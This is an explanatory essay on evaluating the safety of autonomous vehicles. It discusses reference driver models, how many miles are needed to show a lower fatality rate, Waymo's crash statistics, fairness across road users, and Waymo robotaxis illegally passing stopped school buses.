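Good driving involves more than avoiding crashes. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, interprets "careful" as noticing risks in time and "competent" as handling the car well, especially in critical situations. A driver can have either quality without the other, such as a cautious driver who brakes badly or a skilled one who follows too closely. According to the survey, a reference driver who is too careful would make cars too conservative.

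*Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) criticises simulated tests for concentrating on collisions. It proposes a framework that assesses driving behaviour more broadly, in single scenarios and across many, so that authorities can use the same criteria before and after a car goes on the road. The British draft also relies on behaviours, and government agencies have already adapted driving examiners' framework for automated cars.

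The United Nations has published its own reference drivers for an earlier set of guidelines. Suryana and colleagues point out that these cover situations such as another car cutting in, where everyone benefits if the automated car avoids a crash. The reference drivers offer no guidance when people's interests conflict. A reference driver with perfect reactions would still need some basis for deciding how long to wait behind the cyclist on the road with the solid line.

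*Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes filling such gaps with a "driver foundation model" learned from large-scale recordings of human drivers. Evaluators would use this model to judge whether a car is safe, human-like and socially acceptable. The paper criticises existing reference models for neglecting how a car drives when nothing is going wrong.

A model like this could show whether a car brakes more abruptly than people do or confuses other drivers. As a moral standard, it has the weakness that Kim and colleagues identified in learned values. If most of the recorded drivers squeezed past cyclists, the model would classify a car that waits behind one as abnormal. Evaluators could reduce this problem by first using written principles to select the drivers, as the British draft suggests.

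### How many miles prove that a car is safe

Regulators might prefer to count deaths instead of using the models. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how much driving this would take. Chen and colleagues still describe the RAND study as one of the most cited on the safety of self-driving cars.

American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. Suppose that fatalities happen independently and that a fleet has a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile. The probability that it drives $m$ miles without one is $e^{-\lambda m}$. To show with 95% confidence that the fleet's rate is below the human rate, it must complete a distance that a fleet with exactly the human rate would have only a 5% chance of completing without a fatality:

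$$e^{-\lambda m} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take about 12.5 years to drive the required distance. If one fatality occurs during the driving, that distance rises to about 435 million miles.

Cars that are safer than human drivers will often fail this test. A fleet with half the human fatality rate has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. The calculation also assumes that the fleet's fatality rate stays constant, although developers keep changing the software.

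Waymo's cars had driven over 220 million miles by March 2026, according to Quartz (2026). Even with no fatalities, that distance would show only that the fatality rate was below about 1.36 per 100 million miles. Waymo also drives on mapped urban roads, whereas the human fatality rate covers the whole country, including rural roads at night.

More common events provide evidence much sooner. Quartz reports that Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers on the same routes. The evaluator has to count crashes the same way for both groups, because automated cars record contacts that people would never report. Waymo estimates that 43% of the collisions it reported to the federal government, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, changed no vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mph. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety therefore counted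 only crashes that people would typically report to the police, and still found the 68% reduction mentioned earlier.

Both comparisons are with actual drivers, who can be impaired, drowsy or inattentive, as the institute's president points out in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). If careful and competent drivers crash half as often as average, a car with 68% fewer crashes than average has 36% fewer than they do. If they crash a quarter as often, the same car has 28% more crashes than they do. The result is impressive either way, but it can't show that the car meets the legal standard until someone estimates how often careful and competent drivers crash.

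### Why crash rates cannot show fairness

A lower crash rate is compatible with a worse deal for some people. In this invented example, automated cars halve the number of serious injuries per 100 million miles:

| People injured | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 60 | 15 |
| Pedestrians | 25 | 10 |
| Cyclists | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

The total would satisfy anyone who cared only about overall safety, but cyclists suffer two-thirds more injuries than before. The British draft's principle about disproportionate increases in risk would rule this out.

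Separate figures for each group are therefore essential, and Waymo's are encouraging. The Department for Transport cites the company's claims of 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists. But splitting the data makes rare outcomes even harder to measure. If one road death in 50 is a cyclist's, showing that the cyclist fatality rate is below human drivers' rate would take nearly 14 billion miles without a cyclist's death, 50 times the distance needed for road deaths overall.

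Group figures also can't show how a car trades one person's safety against another's. In the earlier example of the cyclist and the lorry, a planner could reduce total risk slightly by passing closer to the cyclist. The car's overall crash rate might be excellent, and the cyclist might even be safer than she was among human drivers, although the car could have protected her much better with little added risk to its passenger. Finding that out requires comparing the car's manoeuvre with the ones it rejected, which crash records don't contain. The automated fleet's statistics may also omit some crashes entirely, such as when an automated car forces another driver to swerve into a tree and drives on untouched.

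An evaluator can get better evidence from ordinary driving, without waiting for anyone to get hurt. A few thousand overtakes would show how much room a fleet leaves for cyclists and whether it leaves less when leaving more would put its own passengers at greater risk.

### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo robotaxi driving around a stopped bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

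The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its stopped buses 19 times since the start of the school year. In one case, a pupil had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. Waymo updated its software in November and in December filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The district reported further violations after the update, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own investigation.

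Waymo said nobody had been injured, so these incidents would not appear in its injury statistics. A fleet can be much better than the average driver at avoiding crashes and still break a rule that every competent driver knows. Evaluators could detect this failure without a reference driver, because the law is specific and cameras on the buses record the vehicles that pass.

According to the recall, the software was at fault, but the cars had not necessarily learned to pass buses by copying people. They might instead have failed to detect the stop arm, applied a badly written rule, or set off again too early after stopping. A run-time check would help prevent a car from setting off too early, but only if the car had detected the stop arm.

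Testing a repair to this behaviour takes far less driving than testing a fatality rate. By the same calculation, about 3,000 encounters with stopped buses without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the car fails less than once in 1,000. A company could stage many of these encounters on a closed track before returning its cars to streets where children get off buses.
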